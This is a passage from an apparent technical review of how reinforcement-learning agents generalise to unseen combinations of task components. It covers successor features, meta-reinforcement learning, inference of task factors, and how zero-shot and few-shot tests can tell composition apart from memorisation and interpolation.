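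The agent must also be skilled enough to test its guesses about which components make up the task. With 224 training tasks, the ordinary CompoSuite agent succeeded on 41% of its attempts at unseen tasks, even with the correct descriptor. An agent like this will still fail 59% of the time when it guesses the right combination. If wrong guesses always fail, each failure multiplies the odds that the guess is right by 0.59, so it takes six failures in a row to cut those odds to less than a twentieth of their starting value. Poor zero-shot skill therefore makes the agent worse at both finding the components and using them in the few-shot test.

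### Successor features

Identification becomes much cheaper if rewards simply add up. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks that share an environment and differ only in their rewards, and wrote the reward at each step as

r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

The features φ describe what has just happened, such as how many red and how many blue objects the agent picked up. The weights w give the value of each feature in the current task, so a new task is a new list of weights.

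For each training task, the agent learns a policy and also that policy's successor features, ψ. These are the totals of each feature that it can expect to collect from now on if it follows the policy, with later steps counting for less. The value of the policy in any task is then

value = ψ₁w₁ + ψ₂w₂ + …

so the agent can work out how well an old policy would do in a new task without trying it. It uses these values through generalised policy improvement. In each state, it considers every available action, calculates the action's value if each stored policy took over afterwards, and chooses the action with the highest value.

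For example, suppose three stored policies have feature totals of (10, 0), (0, 8) and (6, 5). If the agent receives a descriptor with weights (1, 1), it can calculate that the policies are worth 10, 8 and 11 and immediately follow the third, even if that policy was not the best in any earlier task.

Without a descriptor, the agent needs two observations. If it picks up two red objects and one blue for a reward of 3, then one red and three blue for a reward of 4, it knows that

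2w₁ + w₂ = 3
w₁ + 3w₂ = 4

The only solution is (1, 1), and the agent chooses the third policy as before. The two observations give the agent the same information as the descriptor, and once it has that information, the zero-shot and few-shot problems are identical. The observations must be independent, however: a second observation of four red and two blue objects for a reward of 6 would only have repeated the first equation.

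Ten features with four possible weights each give more than a million tasks, but ten independent, noise-free observations identify the right one. Additive rewards meet the condition from the robot grid because the agent can separate each part's contribution. Rostami (2023), in *Robust Internal Representations for Domain Generalization*, describes a similar trade-off between descriptors and data in a different method. His agents learned to map task descriptors to policies, so they relied less on data from each task and could predict a policy for a new task from its descriptor alone.

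#### When the weights are uncertain

Real rewards are noisy and may not fit the features exactly, so the agent has to estimate the weights. If it estimated (1.5, 0.5) in the example above, the three policies would appear to be worth 15, 4 and 11.5. It would choose the first, which is really worth only 10.

The estimate can also be accurate about most states and still lead to a poor policy. The usual method, least squares, picks the weights that minimise the total squared error in the predicted rewards. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the most common states can dominate this fit, so that high-reward states get low predictions and low-reward states get high ones. This matters in a task like lifting, where most states earn almost nothing and a few earn a lot. The study's alternative also widens the gap between the predicted rewards of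 high-reward and low-reward states, and outperformed existing ways of inferring the task in locomotion, manipulation and humanoid control.

Agents can manage with fewer observations by choosing them well. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, built an agent that tracks which reward functions are still plausible and makes optimistic assumptions about them when deciding what to try. It learned to identify and pursue an unseen reward function within a handful of episodes. Nearly all of the adaptation in this few-shot test consists of identifying the reward function, since the agent had learned its behaviours beforehand.

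#### Why the method can miss the best policy

Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the agent's value estimates are exact, generalised policy improvement does at least as well in a new task as every stored policy. It can do better than all of them by switching between them, for instance when one policy is best in one room and another in the next.

But it may not find the best possible policy. Suppose another policy could collect (7, 7), worth 14 with weights of (1, 1). The agent values each action as if a stored policy will take over afterwards. If none of the three stored policies would make use of the first step towards (7, 7), the agent gives that step a low value and may collect only 11.

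A second theorem limits the loss. If the stored policies are optimal for their own tasks, the shortfall from the best policy is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × d + ε)

where d is the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent trained on, φₘₐₓ is the largest size of the feature list, and ε is the largest error in the value estimates. With γ = 0.9, φₘₐₓ = 1, no errors and a distance of 0.1, the shortfall is at most 2. This guarantee is about similarity to a trained task. It promises little for a task that combines familiar features in very different proportions.

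Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy*, found that the shortfall disappears if the stored policies form a convex coverage set. In such a set, for every possible weighting of the features, at least one of the policies is optimal. They also give an algorithm that chooses training tasks to build this set. In the example, the set would have to include the policy that collects (7, 7).

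When this condition holds, however, the agent has already stored the best policy for the new task and only has to select it. The task description is compositional because it breaks the reward into features and weights, but the behaviour can be a stored routine. Perfect performance on new weightings therefore doesn't show that the agent builds new behaviour from parts.

#### Experiments with successor features

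Barreto and colleagues tested their method in a four-room building containing three classes of object. The value of each class changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks, and the agent had to learn the new values from its rewards. On average, it collected more than twice as much reward as a method that reused old policies without successor features, which collected about twice as much as ordinary learning. The advantage remained when the agent had to learn the features from the first 20 tasks. But 20,000 steps is enough time for a lot of ordinary learning, so these averages don't show how fast the agent identified each task.

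In another experiment, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach 12 targets but trained on only four. As it trained, it also improved on the other eight. This was a zero-shot test, since the agent knew which target was current. The designers had helped it a lot by using the distances to all 12 targets as features, including the eight it never practised. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), gave the agent less help by using the rewards of the training tasks as features. The agent had good policies for unseen tasks almost immediately.

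Successor features depend on how the environment responds to actions, so the method doesn't transfer directly to a new robot arm. It can handle a new objective for an arm it was trained on, but it can't detect that the arm has changed.

### Meta-reinforcement learning

Meta-reinforcement learning can train an agent to adapt to changes in both the rewards and the environment. In the version closest to the few-shot test, the agent's network has a memory and receives the current observation, the previous action and the previous reward at each step. During training, the agent makes several attempts at one task, and its memory carries over from each attempt to the next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts, clears the memory and moves on to another task. Exploring on the first attempt may lower the reward there, but the agent learns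 to do it if the information leads to more reward later.

At test time the weights stay fixed and only the contents of the memory change. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) calls this in-context reinforcement learning, by analogy with language models that learn a task from examples in their input. The procedure doesn't require the memory to hold a separate record of each component. It could equally well hold a guess about which training task the current one resembles.

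#### DeepMind's adaptive agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) reports the best-known large experiment, on DeepMind's agent AdA. AdA acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combines a landscape, a set of objects, a goal and some rules. One rule might be that when a black cube comes near a yellow sphere, a purple cube replaces both. AdA always receives the goal in coded form, but the designers can hide some or all of the rules. It then has only part of a task descriptor and must discover the rest by experiment.

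The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks it had never trained on, and scored it against a version trained further on those tasks. On its first attempt, AdA did as well as an agent trained only for single attempts, so learning to adapt had not reduced its zero-shot skill. With up to 13 attempts, it improved on more than 80% of the tasks. The improvement was especially large between one attempt and two.

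On 30 further hand-written tasks, AdA improved about as fast as human players or faster over the same number of attempts. In one of these tasks, some pairs of objects led to a dead end, and AdA tried different pairs until it found one that worked. On later attempts it went for the right objects more efficiently. It looks as if AdA identified the task and then acted on what it had learned, but the same pattern could come from a general habit of trying things and repeating whatever earned reward.

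AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, a minute share of the 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, so it can't have stored a solution for most of them. But the test set excluded only whole tasks that AdA had trained on, not particular pairs of components. A test task could differ from a training task in a single detail, so a routine for the training task might need little change. AdA also failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, which suggests that AdA depended on what its training had covered.

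A plain recurrent network, which compresses its whole history into one running summary, did not adapt in XLand, but networks that could also look back at records of earlier steps did. Larger networks and longer memories helped more when the agent had many attempts than when it had one, which suggests that identifying a task and adapting to it place demands on a network that zero-shot tests mostly don't measure.

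#### Adaptation tests in 2026

Newer methods often use Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Researchers now measure success separately on new instances of familiar kinds of task, such as the same job with the object in a different place, and on kinds of task left out of training, as *METTA* (2026) does. The second test is harder, but it doesn't specifically test unseen combinations. The held-out tasks don't come from a grid of components, so nobody can say whether all of their components occurred in training.

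*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to separating the two problems. Its agent, MetaBFM, uses experience to adapt to an unfamiliar environment and has a general method for pursuing new rewards. The researchers trained it on 10,000 versions of a simulated walking robot's environment, with a reward only for walking. In a 30-episode test on versions it had not trained on, it also adapted to new rewards. On Meta-World, it matched standard meta-reinforcement learning on 45 training tasks and adapted to a simple new reward for reaching a goal in all 50 environments.

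These results show that an agent can combine what it finds out about an environment with a reward that training never paired with that environment. They don't show that the agent breaks the environment into parts, because its memory may hold one overall impression of how the robot responds, with no separate entries for friction, weight and so on.

### Inferring separate task factors

Some methods are designed to identify each component of a task separately. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer with Disentangled Task Representation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent a separate encoder for each axis. Each encoder turns the agent's recent experience into a list of numbers that describes one component, and the policy receives all the lists joined together.

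Training used information about which tasks shared a component. If two tasks had the same goal but different physics, for example, the training procedure pushed the goal encoder to produce the same output for both. It kept a running average of the output for every component and penalised departures from it. For an unseen combination, the agent can join the stored averages for the two components and act at once, or it can gather experience and use the encoders to infer the components.

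The simulated tasks came in three sets, each varying in goal and physics: 400 tasks for a running robot, 225 for a four-legged one and 80 for an arm that puts a peg in a tilted hole. The agent trained on half of each set. On the unseen half, it did better with the stored averages than when it inferred the task from eight attempts. The policy was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the task was identified. Wu and colleagues suggest that an average over many training tasks is more reliable because an estimate from one new task may be biased.

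They then reduced the running robot's training set to 20% of the tasks, with each component appearing in about four, and to 10%, with each appearing in about two. Performance fell, but the stored averages still worked notably better than an uninformative task input.

In the most interesting experiment, an agent trained in simulation practised one peg-insertion task on a real robot to infer the physics of the real world. It combined this with the goals it had learned in simulation, and succeeded in 73.3% of attempts at the other three real tasks without practising them. The agent could use a component learned from one task in others, as composition predicts. However, the hole tilted by 5 degrees in every task and only the direction differed, so a single cautious way of inserting the peg might have worked for several of them. The researchers also supplied the axes and labels, and assumed that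 the components were independent.

#### Separating identification from skills

Another way to isolate identification is to give it to a separate system. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (Shan, Sun and Duncker, 2025) does this with simple tasks from neuroscience. Each task is a sequence of phases, such as watching a stimulus, remembering its direction, and responding towards it or away from it. One system infers which phase the task is in, and a network with a separate part for each phase produces the response.

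Together, the two systems used skills they already had to learn new tasks from a few examples. Their speed suggests that they improved mainly by working out which old responses to use. However, they learned from correct answers rather than rewards. Receiving the correct answer at every moment reveals individual components, and an agent learning from rewards seldom gets such feedback.

*Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (Bakermans, Tano and colleagues, 2025) treats all adaptation as inference. Its model learns a set of components and how they usually combine. On a new task, it searches for the combination that best explains the data, and it can do this from a single example without changing any weights. The learned patterns narrow the search because the model doesn't have to treat every combination as equally likely. The tasks involved learning rules and movements.

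#### Inferring a graph of subtasks

With temporal composition, the agent may have to discover both the parts and their order. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies*, each task is a graph that shows which subtasks the agent must complete before it can start others. For example, the agent might need wood and stone to make a pickaxe, and another tool to get the stone.

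The agent, MSGI, starts without the graph. It explores for a few episodes, with a bonus reward for efficient exploration, then infers the graph and uses it to decide what to do. In two grid worlds and in the strategy game StarCraft II, it inferred the graphs accurately and adapted more efficiently than earlier methods, including ones that learn to adapt without an explicit graph.

A graph can reduce the evidence an agent needs to identify a task, for the same reason that separate axes can. With ten subtasks, there are 90 possible direct links from one to another and 2⁹⁰ possible combinations of those links, though many contain impossible loops. But an agent that sees a subtask become available just after it has collected wood gets evidence about one link without having to test complete graphs. As with the modular networks in zero-shot tests, though, people decided to represent the task as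 a graph and chose the subtasks.

### What the speed of adaptation can show

An agent that reaches 80% success on its fifth attempt has adapted quickly, but it may have done so in several ways. It may have identified the task's components and combined its skills for them. It may have recognised the task as similar to one it already knew and reused that routine. Or it may be a fast learner that would have done just as well with unfamiliar components.

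Some tests are built to reward agents that have learned how to learn. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, and tests it on others such as Mastermind and a maze. The games differ so much that a fixed policy from one is no use in another. Success on such a test is evidence of this ability, but provides little evidence of whether the agent can recombine parts.

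Researchers can use learning curves to distinguish between the three explanations if they compare several kinds of task of similar difficulty, all without a descriptor. The table shows the learning curve expected under each explanation.

| | Trained combination | Unseen combination | Task with one new component |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Composition** | fast rise | fast rise to a similar level | slower rise, while the agent learns the new part |
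| **Recognition of a stored task** | fast rise | fast rise to the level of the best stored routine, then flat | the same, usually at a lower level |
| **Fast ordinary learning** | fast rise | steady rise | steady rise at a similar rate |

If composition and ordinary learning both improve performance quickly, a study that reports only the middle column can't distinguish them. The right-hand column is the most useful addition, because composition gives the agent a head start only with components it knows.

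If the agent only needs to identify the components, its success rate should level off at about the rate it achieves with a descriptor. If it keeps climbing past that rate, the agent must be learning something else too. Researchers should also look at single runs. An agent that suddenly works out what it is holding will show a jump, but if the jump comes on the second attempt in one run and on the sixth in another, the average over many runs will look like gradual learning.

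Another test is to change one component partway through without clearing the agent's memory. On the four-axis grid, an agent might identify all four components and then get a new arm. It should need at most four more attempts if it keeps a separate record of each axis and knows which one changed. An agent that stores a single guess about the whole task would have to start again. The real-robot experiment by Wu and colleagues resembles this test, since the agent kept what it had inferred about the physics when the goal changed.

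None of these curves reliably separates composition from interpolation. An agent might work out within two attempts that a new task lies between two familiar ones, and blend its responses to them as quickly as a composing agent would select the right parts. This is plausible in the running-robot tasks, because the target speeds and physical quantities such as mass and friction all vary along a scale. A test can rule this out only if it uses components for which a blend would fail, such as the box, the plate and the dumbbell.

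## Studies that compare the two tests

A direct comparison would test one agent on one set of unseen combinations and change only whether the agent receives a descriptor or how much experience it gets. Few studies come close to this. Two of the studies below use reinforcement learning, and in both the agent composes skills in sequence. The others use imitation or supervised learning, where a network learns from correct answers, or an AI agent that writes control programs.

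### Crafting with and without a plan

In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) trained agents in a two-dimensional crafting game modelled on Minecraft. To reach a gold nugget, for example, an agent has to collect wood and iron, turn them into a bridge at a workbench, and use the bridge to cross water. It earns a reward only for finishing the whole task. During training, each task comes with a sketch, a list of named steps such as "get wood", without any explanation of what the names mean.

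The modular agent has a separate small network for each name. It runs the networks in the order of the sketch, and each one controls the agent until it outputs a stop action. Since "get wood" appears in several sketches, the same network has to work in all of those tasks, whatever the next step is.

The researchers held out two four-step tasks. In the zero-shot test, the agent received the sketch for the new task and ran the matching networks in order, without further learning. In the other test, it received no sketch, and a new high-level policy learned by trial and error which network to run next. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

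| Agent | Training condition | New tasks, with a sketch | New tasks, no sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modular** | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| **Joint** (one network that reads the sketch) | 0.49 | 0.01 | – |
| **Independent** (a separate network per task) | 0.44 | – | 0.01 |
| **Option-critic** (finds its own skills, without sketches) | 0.47 | – | 0.42 |

The modular agent did equally well in both tests. We'd expect this if, without a sketch, it lacked only the right order of steps, because once it found that order, it would run the same networks as it did with a sketch and should succeed about as often.

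The second test was not really a few-shot test, because Andreas and colleagues report success after learning had converged rather than after a fixed small number of episodes. The 0.76 therefore shows that the agent could eventually find a suitable sequence, but not how quickly. Practice alone can't explain this score, because the independent agent also practised the new tasks and reached only 0.01. It had to find the reward by choosing individual movements, while the modular agent chose among skills it had already learned.

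The joint network received the same sketches as the modular agent and completed about half of its training tasks but almost none of the new ones, so giving an agent task descriptors doesn't ensure that it will generalise to new tasks. Andreas and colleagues attribute this failure to overfitting. The modular agent didn't have to learn how to read a list of steps, because its designers had already assigned a network to each step name. All of these figures are rough because only two tasks were held out. An average of 0.77 could mean near-perfect success on one task and about 0.54 on the other.

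The option-critic agent's score was modest, but without ever seeing a sketch, it did nearly as well on the new tasks as in training. The skills it found for itself seem to have been reusable, even if they weren't very good.

Results for the subtask-graph agent MSGI allow a closer comparison. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* used a scale on which 0 is the reward of an agent that picks available subtasks at random and 1 is the reward of an agent that is given the true graph. MSGI's score is therefore the share of the benefit of being given the graph that it recovered from experience. In one of the grid worlds, MSGI trained with 10 episodes of exploration per task and kept improving when the test allowed up to 20. A standard recurrent meta-learner stopped improving on larger graphs, and sometimes got worse, once it passed the number of episodes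 it had trained with.

### One demonstration of each combination

In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained policies by imitation, keeping the descriptor fixed and varying the experience. In the main task, a simulated arm picks up one of four objects, places it in one of four containers and presses one of four buttons, giving 64 combinations. The policy always receives an instruction that names the object, the container and the button.

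A policy was first trained on only four tasks: object 1 with container 1 and button 1, object 2 with container 2 and button 2, and so on. It did well on those four but succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at the other 60. After brief training on 64 more demonstrations, one for each combination, its success rate on the 60 rose to 54.7%. A policy trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse.

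By the second measurement, the policy had therefore seen one demonstration of every combination in the test, so the 54.7% is not a zero-shot score. It is not a score on the usual few-shot test either, because the policy also had, throughout, an instruction that named the components.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the first policy already had the skills but couldn't choose the right ones for an unfamiliar instruction. This is plausible because the object, container and button always had the same number in the training set, so a policy could succeed by reading only the object in each instruction.

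A real robot made this kind of mistake in *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026). The demonstrations showed four coloured cubes, each placed on the plate of the same colour. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, the comparison policy put it on the blue plate. It could carry out both halves of the task, but it used the plate that had always gone with that cube in the demonstrations. A policy trained with the study's own method used the green plate.

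The jump to 54.7% may instead reflect general skills the policy learned in the first round of training, such as recognising objects and moving the arm smoothly, which would help it learn any new task from one demonstration. This wouldn't require a separate skill for each component. However, another result favours the steering explanation. The researchers also fine-tuned the policy on only 16 of the 64 combinations and saw a similar trend. At least 44 of the 60 test combinations then had no demonstration at all, so the policy can't have improved on those by learning each one directly.

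Another policy received only the part of the instruction it needed at each stage, chosen by a hand-written tracker. It did well on unseen combinations even with sparse training, so sparse demonstrations contain enough information to learn the separate skills, although this doesn't prove that the ordinary policy had learned them. The design fails when parts of the instruction interact, as in another task where the arm had to put two objects in different containers. The right place for the first object depended on an instruction about the second, which the policy hadn't yet received.

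*Encore* (2026) varied experience of a task's parts instead of the whole task. In this study an AI agent writes a program to control a robot, tries it and revises it. The agent was given a new task, either with demonstrations that included its two halves or with no demonstrations. Its first program succeeded in 18 of 30 cases with demonstrations and in one of 30 without. After revision, the final programs succeeded in 1,435 of 1,500 attempts with demonstrations and 1,409 of 1,500 without, so the benefit of seeing the parts beforehand is barely visible in the final scores.

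### Covering the pairs

Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the grid a policy must be trained on to succeed on unseen combinations. The success rate was 0.8% with 4 training tasks, 23.9% with 8 and 82.3% with 16. The policies' prediction error on their training tasks was nearly the same in all three cases, so the weaker policies had learned their own tasks about as well but lacked variety in their training.

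Training on a variety of pairs helped most. Each combination contains three pairs: object and container, object and button, and container and button. Among policies trained on the same number of tasks, success on an unseen combination was generally higher when more of its pairs had appeared in training.

Covering every pair takes only 16 tasks. The table shows one such set. Each entry is the button to press for that object and container.

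| | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 | Container 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Object 2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **Object 3** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Object 4** | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every button appears once in each row and once in each column, so each of the 48 pairs occurs exactly once. Sixteen tasks chosen at random would cover about 33 of the 48 pairs on average. A policy trained on 16 tasks that include each pair once succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the 48 tasks left out of training. A policy trained on all 64 tasks succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall.

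When the researchers took a policy trained on the 16-task set and trained it further on one demonstration of every combination, its success on combinations outside that set sometimes fell. They suspect that it overfitted to the 64 new demonstrations.

### When a description helps and when it hurts

The closest match to the two tests comes from supervised learning. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) used puzzles like small Sudokus, with two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. One model received a description of the rules, a second received two solved puzzles that obeyed them, and a third received neither. The three models had the same basic design, and each trained the way it was tested. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved completely.

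| Test | Nothing | Description | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination of familiar rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| Familiar rules never paired in training | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| New rule whose components had occurred together in pairs | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| New rule with a pair of components that had never occurred together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

The first column is a necessary baseline because the numbers already in the grid often reveal the solution, even to a model that isn't given the rules. For ordinary new combinations, the description was slightly better than examples, though examples were better after shorter training. For rules that had never appeared together in training, the description gave almost no improvement over the baseline. For a new kind of rule, such as a link between two columns when every link in training had joined two rows, the model did worse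 with the description than with no information.

Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a model that always receives a correct description never has to work out rules from the grid, so it has no other method to use when it can't interpret the description. To check this, they blanked out the description for half of the training puzzles. Success in the last row rose from 34.6% to 58.8%, while success on ordinary new combinations fell by about two points. The low score therefore came partly from how the model had learned to use the description.

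Fehr and Torr (2026) found a similar reversal in *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, also with supervised learning. Their puzzles, from the ARC-1D set, are rows of coloured cells with a hidden transformation, such as mirroring a pattern or filling a gap. A hypernetwork (a network that outputs another network's weights) takes three solved examples as input and produces a tiny network to carry out the transformation. One version also receives an identifier for the transformation.

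| | With identifier | Without identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar transformations, whole row correct | 93.0% | 57.4% |
| New compositions, individual cells correct | 67.7% | 75.5% |
| New compositions, whole row correct | 0.05% | 1.00% |

The identifier helped a great deal with familiar transformations but lowered the share of correct cells on new compositions. Neither version could really compose. The last row of results comes from 2,000 puzzles and represents one success against 20, and 16 of those 20 came from a single composition. Getting three quarters of the cells right isn't strong evidence of composition either, because a network may do that by leaving most of a row unchanged.

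The identifier was also a poor descriptor for this purpose. In training, each transformation had its own fixed list of numbers. For a new composition, the researchers added the lists for its two transformations. The network had never received such a sum in training, and the sum is the same for "mirror, then fill" as for "fill, then mirror". Both versions also saw three examples, so the study compares examples alone with examples plus an identifier. It doesn't test what a well-designed descriptor could do without examples.

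The format of a descriptor can greatly change a zero-shot score. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) used supervised learning to train networks on 45 of 50 simple laboratory tasks, such as pointing towards the stronger of two stimuli, and tested them on the other five. Networks given an arbitrary label for each task averaged 39% correct on the first attempt. The average was 83% for networks given written instructions processed by the best of several language models, and 88% for networks given a code that listed each task's components.

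Networks trained with arbitrary labels reached 60% when the researchers built the label for a new task by adding and subtracting the labels of related tasks, as in Oh and colleagues' analogies. Some of the failures at 39% must therefore have come from the label, since the networks did better with a more informative one.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The findings about reading descriptors probably carry over from imitation learning to reinforcement learning. In both, the policy turns observations and a descriptor into actions, and it can learn to ignore part of the descriptor. For example, the joint agent in the crafting game, which was trained by reinforcement learning, partly learned its training tasks from their sketches but could not perform a new task from its sketch.

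A policy would probably improve more slowly from rewards than from demonstrations, because a demonstration gives much more information than a reward. Wang and colleagues' policy reached 54.7% with one demonstration per task, but it would probably achieve far less with one attempt per task and a reward at the end.

Covering the pairs is not always enough. In CompoSuite, a random 56 of the 256 tasks cover about 98% of all pairs of components, yet agents trained that way succeeded on at most 18% of unseen tasks. Those agents learned by trial and error and were poor even at the tasks they practised, which explains part of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results. The type of composition may explain more of it, since it is temporal in Wang and colleagues' tasks and functional in CompoSuite. Wang and colleagues expect that longer tasks may require covering larger groups of components.

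### The four possible outcomes

Here, an agent passes either test if it does nearly as well on unseen combinations as on comparable trained ones, and clearly better than an agent without the earlier training. The few-shot test in the table is the usual one, without a descriptor.

| Zero-shot test | Few-shot test | What it suggests | An alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | **Pass** | The agent can reuse parts and can work out which ones it needs. | The "new" combinations require almost the same behaviour as trained ones. |
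| **Pass** | **Fail** | The agent can combine parts when told what they are, but can't identify them. | It had too little practice, or the rewards said too little about each part. |
| **Fail** | **Pass** | The agent has the parts, but the descriptor doesn't steer them. | It learned the new task during practice, with little help from old parts. |
| **Fail** | **Fail** | The agent has no parts that it can reuse. | It has separate parts, but they aren't good enough to finish any task reliably. |

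The modular crafting agent comes closest to the first outcome, except that it had unlimited practice. The alternative explanation in that row is a real risk when the combinations are sequences. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) trained networks on chains of simple operations, such as sorting a list, filtering it and finding its most common item. Some chains look different but give the same result. For example, sorting a list doesn't change which item is most common. The networks succeeded on new chains that were equivalent to trained ones and failed on others. In a crafting game, "get wood, get iron" and "get iron, get wood" might likewise count as different combinations even though an agent could treat them almost identically.

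Wu and colleagues' agent is the best example of the second outcome, though a mild one. It did better with stored averages for the right components than when it had to infer them from eight attempts. An experimenter can check the alternative by giving the agent more attempts, or rewards for individual steps, and seeing whether it then does as well as it did with the stored averages.

The result for Wang and colleagues' first policy resembles the third outcome, although the policy still received its instruction during the extra training. They were right to compare it with a policy trained from scratch, because an agent that gains nothing from the parts it has already learned should learn no faster than an untrained one. An even better comparison would be with an agent that had trained for just as long on unrelated objects, because that agent would also have learned to move the arm.

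Wang and colleagues found the last outcome in a smaller experiment with human demonstrations, where they trained a policy on nine of 27 combinations, again covering every pair. It succeeded in 11.7% of attempts at trained combinations and 13.0% at unseen ones. This result is easy to misread, because the policy failed by any fixed standard but did no worse on unseen combinations. A pass therefore has to be defined relative to performance on trained combinations, though we can't learn much from an agent this weak on both.

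### Whether one test is stricter

An agent that passes the few-shot test may still fail the zero-shot test, even though the few-shot test looks harder because the agent has to identify the components before it can use them. Several of these networks didn't understand their descriptors. Such an agent may have usable skills, misread the descriptor in the zero-shot test, and then find the right skills through practice in the few-shot test. The evidence that this happens is indirect, since Wang and colleagues never removed the instruction and Gangloff and Hůla trained a separate model for each condition.

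Conversely, the modular CompoSuite agent trained on 224 tasks passes the zero-shot test but can't attempt the few-shot one, because that test doesn't provide the task descriptor the agent needs to choose its modules. So neither test is stricter for all agents.

The zero-shot test is a stricter check of whether the parts work together, because the agent can't fix a bad combination through practice. The agent has to do more to identify the parts in the few-shot test, but that test becomes easier with every extra episode.

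How much a descriptor helps can depend on how much experience the agent already has, so the two benefits don't simply add up. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of learning from examples to calculate how many demonstrations a description is worth. In one case, a precise and complete description was worth 106 demonstrations to a learner that had seen none, and 103 to a learner that had already seen 100. But a description that covers only three of five unknown quantities is worth about three demonstrations at first, because the learner still knows nothing about the other two. Once demonstrations have filled that gap, a precise partial description can be worth far more. Being told only which arm it has may therefore help an agent little on its first attempt but a lot after some practice.

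Measuring this in reinforcement learning would require an environment where the experimenter can control how much of a task's description the agent sees. XLand, the simulated world used in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, already allows this. Its designers can show a rule in full, hide one object in it, hide the condition that triggers it, or reveal only that a rule exists. Researchers could run the same agent on the same unseen combinations at each of these levels and score every attempt, starting with the first. This would show how much practice each piece of the description replaces.

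## Telling composition from memory and interpolation

Most of the scores reported so far fit more than one explanation of how the agent succeeded. To choose between them, researchers need tests whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct. The distance between the test tasks and the training tasks matters, as does whether an agent could find the right behaviour just by adding up what it knows about each component.

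### Memorisation and leakage

An agent that only memorises has no stored response for an unseen combination, so it has to reuse a routine from another task. Reused routines should usually fail in CompoSuite, so memorisation alone poorly explains high success there.

This argument assumes that the combinations really are unseen, but an unseen task may be nearly the same as a trained one. When researchers gave the ordinary CompoSuite agent a descriptor with the wrong obstacle, its success fell much less than it did with the wrong arm, object or objective. The agent had apparently learned to behave in much the same way whatever the obstacle. An unseen task is hardly new to this agent if training included the same arm, object and objective with a different obstacle, which was almost always the case with 224 training tasks.

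Researchers can also leak information about the test when they choose which network to report. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained vision models to recognise unseen pairings of properties such as colour and shape, and kept the version of each model that scored best on those pairings. They did this deliberately to measure the models' best performance, but the same practice would inflate an estimate of ordinary performance. The expert recordings that Hussing and colleagues released leak information more subtly, because the agent that produced them had also trained on the test tasks.

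Careful design can rule out most leakage. Interpolation is harder to exclude, because an agent can blend the responses it learned for different tasks into one that it never learned for any single task.

### Counting neighbours

Interpolation works best when the agent has practised tasks close to the new one. Two tasks are neighbours if they differ in exactly one component. In CompoSuite, each task has 12 neighbours, because each of the four axes has three other components. The table gives the expected number of neighbours that an agent has practised.

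| Training set | Trained neighbours of an unseen task, on average | Unseen tasks with no trained neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| **224 random tasks** | 10.5 | almost none |
| **56 random tasks** | 2.6 | 5% |
| **56 tasks, restricted sampling** | 1.0 | 31% |

With random sampling, the average number of trained neighbours per test task is 12 times the share of the other 255 tasks that are in the training set. In the version of restricted sampling that restricts the IIWA arm, the agent trains on one IIWA task and 55 tasks with other arms, and is tested on the other 63 IIWA tasks. Three neighbours of each test task use a different arm, and each of them has a 55 in 192 chance of being in the training set. The other nine neighbours use the IIWA, but the one IIWA task in the training set is a neighbour of only nine of the 63 test tasks. So six out of seven test tasks have no trained neighbour with the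 right arm.

Success on an unseen task is weaker evidence of composition when the task has more trained neighbours. Suppose, for illustration, that each neighbour gives an interpolating agent an independent 20% chance of finding a good enough response, and that a composing agent succeeds 90% of the time. With ten neighbours, the interpolating agent succeeds 89% of the time, so a success is almost no evidence of composition (a likelihood ratio of 1.0). With three neighbours, it succeeds 49% of the time and the ratio is 1.8. With one, it succeeds 20% of the time and the ratio is 4.5.

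The last figure is probably too generous, because a composing agent may not learn a component properly from a single task. If its success rate fell to 40%, the ratio for a success would be only 2 (40% to 20%). A failure would be only weak evidence against composition, since the composing agent would fail 60% of the time and the interpolating one 80%. Removing neighbours therefore makes success more informative only if the agent can still learn the components.

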